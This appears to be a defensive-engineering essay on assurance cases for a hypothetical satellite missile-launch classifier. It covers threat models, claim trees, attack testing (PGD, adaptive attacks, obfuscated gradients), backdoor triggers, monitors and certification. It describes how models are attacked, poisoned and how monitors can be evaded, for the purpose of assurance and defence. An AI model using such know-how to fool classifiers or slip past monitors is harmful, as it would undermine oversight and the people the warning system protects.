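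The top claim needs an expiry date because, after certification, opponents may steal a copy of the model or researchers may publish a better method of attack. The claim might last for 12 months (an invented figure) and lapse earlier if the developers retrain the classifier, the satellites change, a new type of missile appears or the model file leaks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers reassess a fielded system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

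### The threat model

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* illustrates how attacks can target different phases of a machine-learning model's life, so the threat model has to cover years of development as well as the day of an attack. Developers can use the terms in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The institute updated the taxonomy in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*.

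A threat model for the hypothetical classifier could look like this, with every entry invented:

| Aspect | What the attacker can do | What the threat model excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Study a complete copy of the classifier, its threshold and the satellites' positions | Obtaining the keys that sign messages and model files |
| Scene | Stage heat sources, smoke and real missile launches in areas under its control | Setting individual brightness values at the detector |
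| Data links | Read, delay or replace messages | Forging a valid signature |
| Supply | Recruit one person at the developer or a supplier | Recruiting people in two separate organizations |
| Practice | Rehearse without limit on the copy, and stage some trials in view of the satellites | Watching the operators' screens |
| Aim | Fabricate a launch, suppress one, or get the crew to switch the classifier off | Destroying or jamming the satellites |

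Assuming that the attacker has a complete copy of the model is deliberately pessimistic. A thief can copy a file without removing it, so the owners may never learn that it was stolen.

Every exclusion needs a reason and the name of someone who deals with the excluded attack instead. The people who protect satellites deal with attempts to destroy one, and such an attack would be hard to miss. The safety of the signing keys belongs in a separate case. The exclusion of a second recruit is the weakest entry in the table, and a reviewer should press the developers on it, because an intelligence service that can recruit one person may well recruit two.

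### Separate claims for fabrication and suppression

A single claim covering both fabrication and suppression could hide a weakness in either. Suppose testers make 100 attempts to fabricate a launch and 100 to suppress one, and the classifier gives the right answer in 190 of the 200. Its success rate is 95 percent, but all ten errors could be missed real launches.

The two errors also have different consequences. A fabricated launch will probably be discovered within minutes, because no missile comes into the radars' view, though leaders may already have joined a conference by then. If a real launch is suppressed, the radars may well detect the missile, but leaders will have lost the time that the satellites were supposed to give them.

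Both claims must hold at the same threshold. Otherwise the developers could demonstrate resistance to fabrication at a high threshold and resistance to suppression at a low one, even if no single threshold achieves both. An opponent could also use fabrication to prepare for suppression, by staging false launches until the annoyed crew gets permission to raise the threshold and then firing a missile that scores just below the new one.

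### No safe default

A faulty weapon can safely do nothing, and autonomous vehicles often have a safe state too. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a vehicle whose sensors have all failed could slow down and stop, and Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that returns control to its driver when the light gets too low. The classifier has no such state, because a missile keeps flying while the classifier is stopped.

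If the classifier showed a score of 0 when it failed, the failure would look the same as a quiet sky, and if it showed 1, every failure would cause a false alarm. Reporting that the score is unavailable avoids both errors, but an opponent may be able to trigger that message, perhaps by staging scenes so unlike the training data that the classifier's own checks reject them. The opponent could then disable the classifier just before launching.

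The Ministry of Defence wants careful thought about whether defence systems that an adversary may push outside their intended conditions should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means continuing to work. Warning has to fail operational, and this applies to the whole warning chain more than to the classifier. If the classifier stops, the crew must be able to carry on with the unprocessed images and the older software as well as they did before they had it. That becomes harder with time, because crews who have relied on the classifier's marks for years may be out of practice, and somebody may have retired the older software to save money.

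A silent classifier therefore has to count as a way to hide a launch. Including it splits the top claim into two. Both claims cover release 1 of the classifier when used to mark launches in infrared sequences. They apply at the delivered threshold, with the specified satellites and a trained crew, for 12 months after certification or until an expiry event.

- **Fabrication claim:** No attacker within the threat model can use the classifier to make the crew report a launch that did not happen and that they would not have reported without the classifier.
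- **Suppression claim:** No attacker within the threat model can use the classifier, or its failure, to make the crew miss a real launch that they would have reported without it, or report that launch more than ten seconds later than they would have.

The ten-second figure is invented, and the warning commanders would have to set the real one. Neither claim contains a probability, so a single successful attack in an exercise would refute it. Bloomfield and colleagues treat confidence as something attached to a claim, and the certifying authority would decide how much is enough, so the developers would not have to prove the claims beyond doubt.

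Because the comparison is with an unaided crew, a decoy convincing enough that the crew would have reported it from the unprocessed images does not count against the classifier. Such a decoy is still a serious danger, and the case for the warning system as a whole has to address it.

### The claim tree

An attack through the classifier succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong score or none (*W*), the crew's report changes as a result (*R*), and the error stays uncorrected until it is too late (*U*). Preventing any one of these stops the attack. The attacker can cause *W* through what the classifier receives or through how its developers built it, so *W* has two branches of the tree. *R* and *U* have one each. The fifth branch covers upkeep, because the claims in the other four can stop being true.

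| Branch | Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | The classifier is right about every scene the attacker can stage, provided trained analysts can judge that scene correctly. Nobody can alter images or scores in transit undetected. | Attack tests by people who know the defences, trials with real heat sources, mathematical proofs where they exist, tests of the signature checks | A scene that fools the classifier but not the analysts, or an altered message that passes the checks |
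| Training data and model file | The installed model contains no planted behaviour that the attacker can use. | The history of each recording and label, searches for hidden triggers, a comparison of the installed file with the certified one | A trigger that works, or an installed file that differs from the certified one in a way the attacker can use |
| Limits on influence | A wrong or missing mark cannot by itself change what the crew reports. | Designs showing that the classifier cannot hide data, exercises in which crews receive wrong marks | A crew that overlooks a visible launch because it carries no mark |
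| Detection and recovery | The crew notices an attack on the classifier within a stated time, then works as well as it would have without the classifier. | Unannounced drills, including attacks that force the classifier to stop | An attack that nobody notices in time, or a crew that has become worse at working unaided |
| Upkeep | The other four claims stay true until the case expires, or someone withdraws the classifier. | Repeated attack tests, a watch on satellites and threats, full tests of each new release | Another claim becomes false while the classifier stays in service |

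The rule of two measures, borrowed from nuclear surety, requires two independent branches of the tree for each attack in the threat model, so the tree can serve as a checklist. For a staged heat source, these could be the classifier's own resistance and the limits on its influence. The classifier's resistance to ordinary staged scenes offers little protection against a backdoor, because somebody built that weakness in. The developers would have to rely on their checks of the data and model file, backed by the limits on influence or by detection.

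In the branch on sensor inputs, the condition about trained analysts means the model isn't required to make impossible distinctions. If a staged fire looks exactly like a missile plume to the satellite, no classifier could tell the two apart from the images alone.

The branch on training data and the model file includes the claim that neither contains a trigger. The absence of something is always difficult to show, and a search that finds no trigger may have been designed for the wrong kind. A recording of unknown origin in the training data would be a reason for doubt that the developers have to answer, but it would not refute the claim.

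A mark that never affected anyone's behaviour would be harmless but useless, so the mark must be able to draw attention to a sequence without being a sufficient reason to report a launch. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, the Ministry of Defence recommends that a subject matter expert check its output. For the classifier, this would help much more against fabrication than against suppression, because an expert who reviews only marked sequences never sees a launch that went unmarked. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, when they decide how much safety the component itself must provide.

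For detection, Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of automatic monitor. An environment monitor checks for conditions in which the model performs badly, a health monitor checks the model's internal state for signs of trouble, and a behaviour monitor checks whether inputs or outputs break known limits. All three could be useful, but a well-made attack might get past them. For example, a score of 0.2 for a disguised launch would look normal. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in input can produce a large change in output, which the monitor may miss if the output stays within its permitted range. They also warn that overzealous monitors can make the wider system unsafe. Such a monitor could help an opponent who wanted the classifier switched off.

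Upkeep includes checking that an update has not weakened the model. Training on new data can make a model lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Under JSP 936, teams that update a model must test its existing behaviour as well as the new. For the classifier, this means repeating the old attack tests on every release, including those for attacks that an earlier release had learned to resist.

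### What published patterns offer

Developers can take much of the tree's structure from published work, although they will have to add most of the attackers themselves.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the most detailed guide to building a case around a learned model. Its six stages cover defining the component's safety role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with a reusable piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The process produces 34 items of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published case for an automatic brake that detects pedestrians. The AMLAS approach to verification data would suit a case about deception very well. People with a separate mindset, and ideally a separate team, should collect data that test the model "to breaking point" and keep them hidden from the developers. But they look for realistic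 ways in which the model may fail, and are not told to design scenes against it as an opponent would.

Hawkins and colleagues mention attackers only briefly, listing "adversarial behaviours" at the deployment stage as one possible source of erroneous inputs. A larger gap is that the top claim in AMLAS is only that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The argument assumes that those requirements are correct, which the case for the whole system has to show. If the requirements don't cover deception, the developers could complete an AMLAS case in which every claim was true, even though an opponent could easily fool the classifier. They can prevent this by writing the fabrication and suppression claims into the requirements. AMLAS permits security requirements when they affect the safety of the model's output, as they clearly do for a warning model.

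Bloomfield and colleagues' templates, which the British defence laboratory Dstl commissioned, are more useful for recording doubts and planning recovery. Bloomfield and colleagues list poisoned training data as a possible reason to distrust a model, and they recommend treating safety and security together. However, the vehicles and drones they had in mind have only passive defences and should be "reasonably resilient" to hostile actors. Deciding which threats matter in a particular deployment may take further analysis.

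One of their calculations illustrates how much that further analysis could change. Suppose five independent sensors each detect 90 percent of the objects they should (a recall of 0.9), and 90 percent of each sensor's detections are correct (a precision of 0.9). They calculate that a majority vote raises both figures to 0.991. They caution that this result depends on the sensors' independence, which shared problems such as rain or a gap in the training data can undermine. An opponent can also undermine it by finding a scene that deceives three sensors at once.

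Kapusta and colleagues wrote their framework for the US Department of Defense, so it is the closest of the four to the classifier's setting. Their top claim is that a system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". They call for rigorous red-teaming, in which testers play the opponent, and explain how separate reviews can miss an attack. For example, a security team looks for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither notices that a manipulated input could make the robot move dangerously. The framework's main strength is that it brings these reviews into one argument.

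However, it leaves the criteria and methods to each developer. It also defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely a particular opponent is to attempt a particular deception. The words "within its defined scope" are also a problem, because the opponent will try to push the classifier outside that scope. If the developers treat staged scenes as out of scope, the top claim can be true even if those scenes easily fool the classifier.

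JSP 936, the strongest of the four documents on attackers, closes this loophole by requiring assurance to cover behaviour outside the intended operating conditions wherever this is reasonably likely. The Ministry of Defence recognizes that adversaries may cause such departures. Security analyses must consider misleading inputs and poisoned training data, and teams must document where all their training and test data came from. Teams must not adopt AI at all if the problems of assuring a model present too much risk.

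But JSP 936 is a British directive that does not bind an American program office, and it is a set of requirements with no argument connecting them. A team could use it to check which topics a case covers but would still have to decide how much evidence each one needs. The ministry describes the directive as an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A British research project's page of *Supporting Resources* lists the directive's Part 2, which contains the practical guidance, as unavailable to the general public. The UK's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

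Security guidance has the opposite gap. *Principles for the security of machine learning*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers attacks on learned models, but the centre notes that it is not a comprehensive assurance framework. The classifier's developers would need to combine the security literature's descriptions of attackers with the argument structure used in safety engineering.

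### A threat model that shrinks

The claim that every attack in the threat model fails becomes easier to satisfy each time developers remove an attack. If the threat model contains no attacks, the claim is true of every classifier.

This can happen gradually, through steps that each look reasonable. Suppose testers find a way to suppress detection of a launch by lighting fuel fires around the launch site. Retraining and recertifying the classifier would take many months. Somebody points out that the testers worked from a complete copy of the model, which an opponent would struggle to obtain, so the developers remove the copy from the threat model. The testers try again without it and succeed after more attempts, using 12 fires. The developers then limit the attacker to six fires, arguing that intelligence analysts would notice more. None of the attacks the testers have found now counts against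 the suppression claim, even though the classifier has not changed.

Mathematical proofs can have the same fault if the developers choose an attacker to suit the proof. A robustness certificate might guarantee that a classifier's answer for one image will stay the same as long as no brightness value changes by more than a tiny amount. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a user can learn little from such a guarantee, for changes below 0.06, about how the model will perform in rain. The user would learn no more about how it would respond to a ring of fires.

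If the threat model excludes an attack that would cost the opponent less than the attacks it includes, it describes the wrong opponent. A country that can build intercontinental missiles can afford to set 12 fires and bribe someone for a model file. People outside the development team who have access to intelligence about likely opponents should settle the threat model before testing begins. If anyone narrows it later, the case should include the test result that prompted the change.

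### Process in place of property

Another common fault is to support a claim about the model with evidence about the people who made it. For example, to support the claim that nobody planted altered recordings in the training data, developers might show that cleared staff followed an approved procedure and that an audit found no departures from it. But if the procedure's designers considered only honest mistakes, an insider could follow it and still submit an altered recording.

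The published patterns leave room for this fault. In AMLAS, the argument about training includes a claim that the development process was appropriate, which the developers support with their own log of decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues divide their claim about training into a well-defined process, competent staff who followed it, and the right results. Of these, only the results are a property of the model. Both patterns also call for tests of the finished model, so neither relies on process alone, but a developer in a hurry could document the process thoroughly and give little evidence of the results. Bloomfield and colleagues favour arguing from properties, and describe a trend towards doing so for new technologies, where conforming to older standards may not establish much.

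Some parts of the case still need process evidence. Nobody can tell from a recording alone whether the person who labelled it was honest, so a record of who handled it may be the best evidence available. How far a reviewer should trust a test result also depends on process, such as whether the testers reported to the developers.

A reviewer can tell whether the case relies too heavily on process evidence by considering how that evidence would look if the claim were false. If a supplier had poisoned the recordings before delivery, the developers' staff would still have followed their procedure and passed the audit. The audit therefore cannot support the claim by itself. Searching the trained model for hidden triggers provides better evidence, even though it may miss some, because a poisoned model might fail the search.

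## What attack testing and mathematical proof can each show

The developers of the hypothetical launch classifier have two ways to support the claim that it is right about every scene an opponent can stage. They can attack it and report how often the attacks succeed, or they can try to prove that certain attacks cannot succeed. Even if every test attack fails, the classifier may have a weakness that the testers missed and an opponent would find. A proof rules out the attacks it covers, but it covers only attacks that somebody has described mathematically.

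### Planning the attacks

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can calculate how to fool it using the gradient, which lists how much the score *f*(*x*) would rise or fall if each brightness value went up slightly. To hide a launch from the model, a tester moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats, trimming any change that exceeds an agreed limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent (PGD). It works because the effects of many small changes add up. If each of 81,920 changes lowered the score by 0.00001, together they would lower it by about 0.82, enough to turn a confident detection into a miss.

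An opponent on the ground cannot make those changes one by one, so the testers also have to search over what it could control, such as the number, size, temperature and timing of fires. A simulator turns each arrangement of fires into the images the satellite would record. If the testers can calculate gradients through the simulator, they can improve the arrangement step by step instead of guessing. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) includes an attack of this kind on radar images. The attack changes how a target scatters radio waves and passes the result through a mathematical model of the radar.

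The testers should have the classifier's parameters, its threshold, its training recordings and a description of every defence around it. The threat model already assumes that the opponent has a copy of the classifier, so a test that withheld the classifier's details would partly measure how well the developers keep secrets. Full access also lets the testers try adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. If the developers add a filter that rejects images with unnatural textures, an off-the-shelf attack might fail every time because it creates such textures. An adaptive attacker would search for images that both lower the score and pass the filter.

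Simulated tests will produce some attacks that fail in reality and may miss others that work. In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, testers connect real equipment to a simulated environment. For the classifier, they could use an infrared projector to show staged scenes to a spare satellite detector and send its output through the real processing computers. This would include the detector's noise, blur and automatic adjustments, which a simulator may get wrong. A few outdoor trials, with real fires under a real satellite, could check the projector's accuracy. These would be slow and expensive, and other countries might watch them by satellite, so a campaign might include a few dozen outdoor trials and millions of simulated ones.

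The testers should fix their stopping rules before they start. The rules set the number of attempts, the time and computing power for each, what counts as a success, and what happens after one. Without fixed rules, developers can keep testing until they get a good result. Suppose attacks succeed 1.5 percent of the time. A campaign of 200 attempts then has about a 5 percent chance of recording no successes. If the developers ran 20 such campaigns, making a trivial change to the classifier after each, the chance that at least one would record no successes would be about 63 percent. They could include only that campaign in the assurance case and call the others development work. The case should therefore list every campaign, including the abandoned ones.

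Testers may also find no weakness because they are not very good. The organizers can check this by giving them, without warning, a version of the classifier with a known weakness. If the testers miss it, their failure to break the real version is weak evidence that it can withstand attack.

### Robust accuracy on public benchmarks

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker tries to alter each one within a fixed limit. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, which means no brightness value may change by more than about 3 percent of its full range, an amount that is hard to see.

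Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose organizers attack every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The models' developers had all used adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training and teaching the model the right answers to them. For 166 of the models, the attacks had a limit on each brightness value:

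| Image set | Limit on each value | Models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 percent of images correctly without an attack and 75.28 percent with one. The attacks therefore defeated it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. Its developers built it to resist attacks, and the task has ten easily distinguished classes.

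The robust models also made more mistakes on images that nobody had manipulated. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model makes 0.5 mistakes per 100 images, while the most robust one makes 6.4. Part of the difference comes from the type of network, but the robust CIFAR-10 models were still 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same or a related design. A launch classifier with a similar loss of accuracy would produce more false alarms and missed launches even when nobody was attacking it.

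The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024. Small choices in testing also affect the figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened version of AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images and reported accuracies about 0.5 percent higher than the leaderboard's.

Results for military sensors are scarcer. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) uses MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of vehicle from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The researchers trained eight networks on three-quarters of the images and attacked them on the rest. Five standard attacks with full access to the networks succeeded 70 to 73 percent of the time on average, and between 59 and 85 percent for individual networks. The researchers tested defences separately. *ARMOR* (2026), also about recognizing targets in radar images, defines robustness as accuracy under PGD attacks of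 a given size. This makes networks easy to compare, but an assurance case that relied on this definition would show only that one well-known attack usually fails.

Infrared sensors do not guarantee protection either. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple infrared patches fooled detectors of both pedestrians and vehicles, and notes that existing training methods concentrate on ordinary colour images. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) presents an attack that worked both on a computer and in physical trials, and existing defences could not stop it. The paper also presents a detector designed for this attack, with an F1 score of up to 99 percent (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct). That score is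 weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an opponent who knows how it works.

None of these studies involved a satellite watching for missile exhaust, and open sources contain no robust accuracy figure for that task. The benchmark limits also suit the task poorly, because they allow faint changes to every part of an image, whereas an opponent on the ground would make large changes to a small part of it. A classifier trained to resist faint changes might have no resistance to a large one, such as a bright fire.

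### Defences that later failed

Many published defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner showed in early work that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods for detecting manipulated images. With Athalye, they then examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and got past all seven that relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. In a later study, researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

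A defence obfuscates gradients when it leaves a weakness in place but hides the directions an attacker would follow to exploit it. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero, PGD makes no progress, and the defence seems to work perfectly. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, follow it, and check each result on the complete system.

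Testing has improved since then. Researchers now have standard attacks such as AutoAttack, a published set of principles for designing adaptive attacks, and a tool that automates part of the work. Adversarial training has held up under adaptive attack, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that it scales poorly to large models and that resistance to one type of attack does not carry over to others.

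However, new defences still fail. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes an attack that gets past a leading type of defence, which disguises a model's scores to confuse attackers who can only query it. In a related field, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90 percent against most of the language-model defences it tested. For many of those defences, the previously reported rates were near zero.

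Some defences do better because attacks against them are harder to find. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against patches that an attacker adds to a scene, and found that adaptive attacks easily defeated one called SAC, while another called PAD stayed robust. According to the paper, PAD contains a large, complex model that makes it difficult to optimize an attack. A third defence benefited from randomness, which also made the search harder. If a defence survives because the search is hard, a better search method may defeat it, so a reviewer should give its survival less weight than evidence that the weakness is gone.

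Finding attacks may also become easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences without human help. Testers or an opponent could use an AI agent that did well on it. The fact that six experts failed to break the classifier in three months would then become less reassuring as agents improved, which is another reason for the case to expire.

### What 200 failed attacks support

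Suppose the testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same unknown probability *p* of success. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If n attacks all fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 200 attacks, that limit is about 1.5 percent. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million failed attacks. A simulator running ten attacks a second would need three and a half days, but outdoor trials at one a day would take more than 8,000 years.

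In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same kind of model to argue that nobody could test such software well enough. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testing would be expected to take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The one exception they found was a system that rarely receives an input and can be tested much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their estimate falls to 16 days. Deliberate attacks on a warning system would presumably be rare too, so a claim about each attack is easier to test than a claim about decades of continuous operation.

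However, fast tests are useful only if they are realistic and somebody can tell which answers are right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt then becomes whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method of judging results. Three million simulated attacks on the classifier would support a claim about how it handles simulated fires, clouds and exhaust, but that claim would extend to real ones only if the simulation were realistic.

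Littlewood and Strigini had taken a different approach eighteen years earlier, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). If we count attacks instead of hours, then after 200 failed attacks there is only a 50% chance that the next 200 will all fail too. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, so confidence in a repair requires a new period without failures. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so the developers should restart the count after it.

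All these calculations assume that future attacks resemble the tests. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of real use. Engineers can sometimes meet this requirement for ordinary software by recording how people use it, but they have no record of an opponent's future attacks. Suppose one arrangement of fires in a million fools the classifier. Testers who try 200 random arrangements will almost certainly miss it, and they will be correct to report that less than 1.5 percent of random arrangements succeed. An opponent who finds that arrangement by following the gradient on a stolen copy of the classifier will use only that one, and will succeed nearly every time.

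The attempts are also not fully independent. If one team makes 200 attempts with one method, they may all fail for the same reason, such as a mistake in the team's simulator. It may be fairer to count teams. If five independent teams each try everything they can think of and fail, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the share of comparable teams that could still succeed. A foreign intelligence service might also be more capable than any of these teams. The case should therefore describe who made the failed attempts and how, and present their number as a measure of effort rather than as the probability that the classifier will withstand an attack.

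### A guarantee around one image

A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's output stays the same for every input change within a defined set, including changes that no known attack would make.

Developers can obtain certificates even for large networks by randomized smoothing. They make many copies of an input, add random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and take the majority answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy produces the majority answer with probability *p*, that answer will stay the same for every change to the input smaller than

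*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 in 99 percent of cases. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

The formula works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. If the change has size *d*, the probability of the original answer falls from *p* to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). This bound is above one half, so the original answer keeps its majority, as long as *d* is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

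For the hypothetical classifier, let brightness run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99. Then *R* = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If the change is spread evenly over all 81,920 values, each can change by about 0.004. The guarantee also covers a single pixel changing from black to white in one image, a change of size 1. But if two pixels change by their full range, the size is √2, or about 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. A distant launch or a fire may fill only a few pixels. The certificate therefore covers faint changes across the whole image, which an opponent on the ground would struggle to make, but not a bright spot of a few pixels, which is much easier to make.

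Requiring a larger certified radius would not solve this. Suppose a real launch differs from an empty scene by two fully bright pixels, a distance of 1.41. If the classifier had a certificate of radius 1.16 around each scene, the image halfway between them would fall inside both, and the classifier would have to call it both a launch and not a launch. The two radii can therefore add up to at most 1.41. A classifier that can detect a two-pixel launch must change its answer when those two pixels change, even if an attacker changed them. If developers present a very large certified radius, a reviewer should check that the classifier can still detect small launches.

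The guarantee is also partly statistical, because the developers have to estimate *p* by sampling. The 3/*n* rule is valid here because they draw the noise themselves. If 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. Supporting *p* = 0.999 would require running about 3,000 copies for every new sequence and would increase *R* only to 1.55.

More noise increases the radius if *p* stays the same, but it also obscures the image. With σ = 0.5, the noise is already comparable to the difference between black and white and could hide a plume of a few pixels. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* describes this trade-off for radar images, where random noise often destroys the structure that identifies a target. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the certified radii are typically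 smaller than even changes people cannot perceive.

### Verification software

Verification software tries to prove a property of a network from its stored numbers. It starts with a range for each input, calculates the range that each number in the next layer can take, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the score. For example, if *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*a* − *b* is between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for a launch is above the threshold, no change within the starting ranges can suppress the warning.

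The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. A simple version of the method would put *a* − *a* between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. When the result is inconclusive, the software can divide the problem into smaller cases and try each one, but the number of cases can grow so fast that the software runs out of time.

Researchers compare these programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks ranged from very small ones to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, more than the launch classifier's 81,920 inputs. *The 6th International Verification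 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists networks of much the same sizes for the previous year.

A 94 percent success rate on competition problems does not mean that the software could certify 94 percent of a classifier's images. The people who propose the problems choose the size of the allowed changes, and some problems for the largest classifier let only a single pixel change. Certified accuracy is a better guide. This is the percentage of test images for which the model is right and the software has proved that no allowed change can make it wrong. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

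| Image set | Limit on each value | Accuracy without attack | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

At the 8/255 limit, the best proved accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 35.49 percent, while a model in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.28 percent accuracy under attack. These are different networks, and the one with the proofs was much less accurate even before any attack. Developers who wanted both high accuracy and proofs would have to give up a lot of one to get the other. Time also limited the proofs, since α,β-CROWN reached no answer for about 5 percent of 60,000 problems even with up to 1,000 seconds for each image.

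The verification software can itself be wrong. In the main track, the winner had one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed program had 94. Rounding is another source of error, because many of the methods assume exact arithmetic but the network runs on a computer that rounds. The organizers hope to eventually require each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

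Some test problems have answers known in advance. One set contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD struggle to find, so a tester who relied on PGD might wrongly conclude that these networks were safe.

### Specifying a missile launch

AI is reducing the work needed to produce proofs. Vibecheck, the second-placed program in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. AI systems also produced machine-checked mathematical proofs in 2026. Developers may soon be able to prove many more properties of a network, provided they can state them.

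A proof shows that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. Some networks have a natural specification, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks used as a standard benchmark in the competition. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules about, for example, what the network may advise when another aircraft is close. The launch classifier's inputs are brightness values, and nobody has formally specified which brightness values look like a missile launch. With such a specification, an engineer could program the classifier directly instead of training a model.

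The usual substitute is to take one recording labeled as a launch and prove that the model scores every sequence within a certain distance of it as a launch too. The proof depends on that label being correct. It also applies only near that recording, and a new missile or decoy may be far from every recording. The proof may not reveal a backdoor either, because the trigger could lie outside the set of sequences it covers.

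A simulator could provide a more useful specification. Some of the competition's problems join a classifier to a second network that generates images from a few settings, and the software must prove that the classifier is right for every image within a range of those settings. Developers could do the same with fires, varying their size, position and temperature. This would be much closer to what an opponent can do than faint changes to every pixel. But the proof would cover only scenes the simulator can produce, and an opponent could use smoke that the simulator lacks. The provable ranges may also be tiny. One benchmark about a moving camera uses movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

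Developers could also prove that the classifier follows a simple rule that they can state exactly, such as that its score never falls when any pixel gets brighter. This would guarantee that an opponent who could only add heat to the scene could not hide a launch by lighting fires around it, assuming that the satellite did not adjust its settings in response. But the rule is easy to state because it leaves out most of what distinguishes a launch from other bright things. It would force the classifier to score sun glint at least as high as a launch whenever the glint was at least as bright in every pixel, which would make false alarms more likely and fabrication easier.

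Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the real product and environment may differ from that description. Bridge engineers can allow for such differences by making the structure stronger than their calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent. In their 2011 article, they added that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

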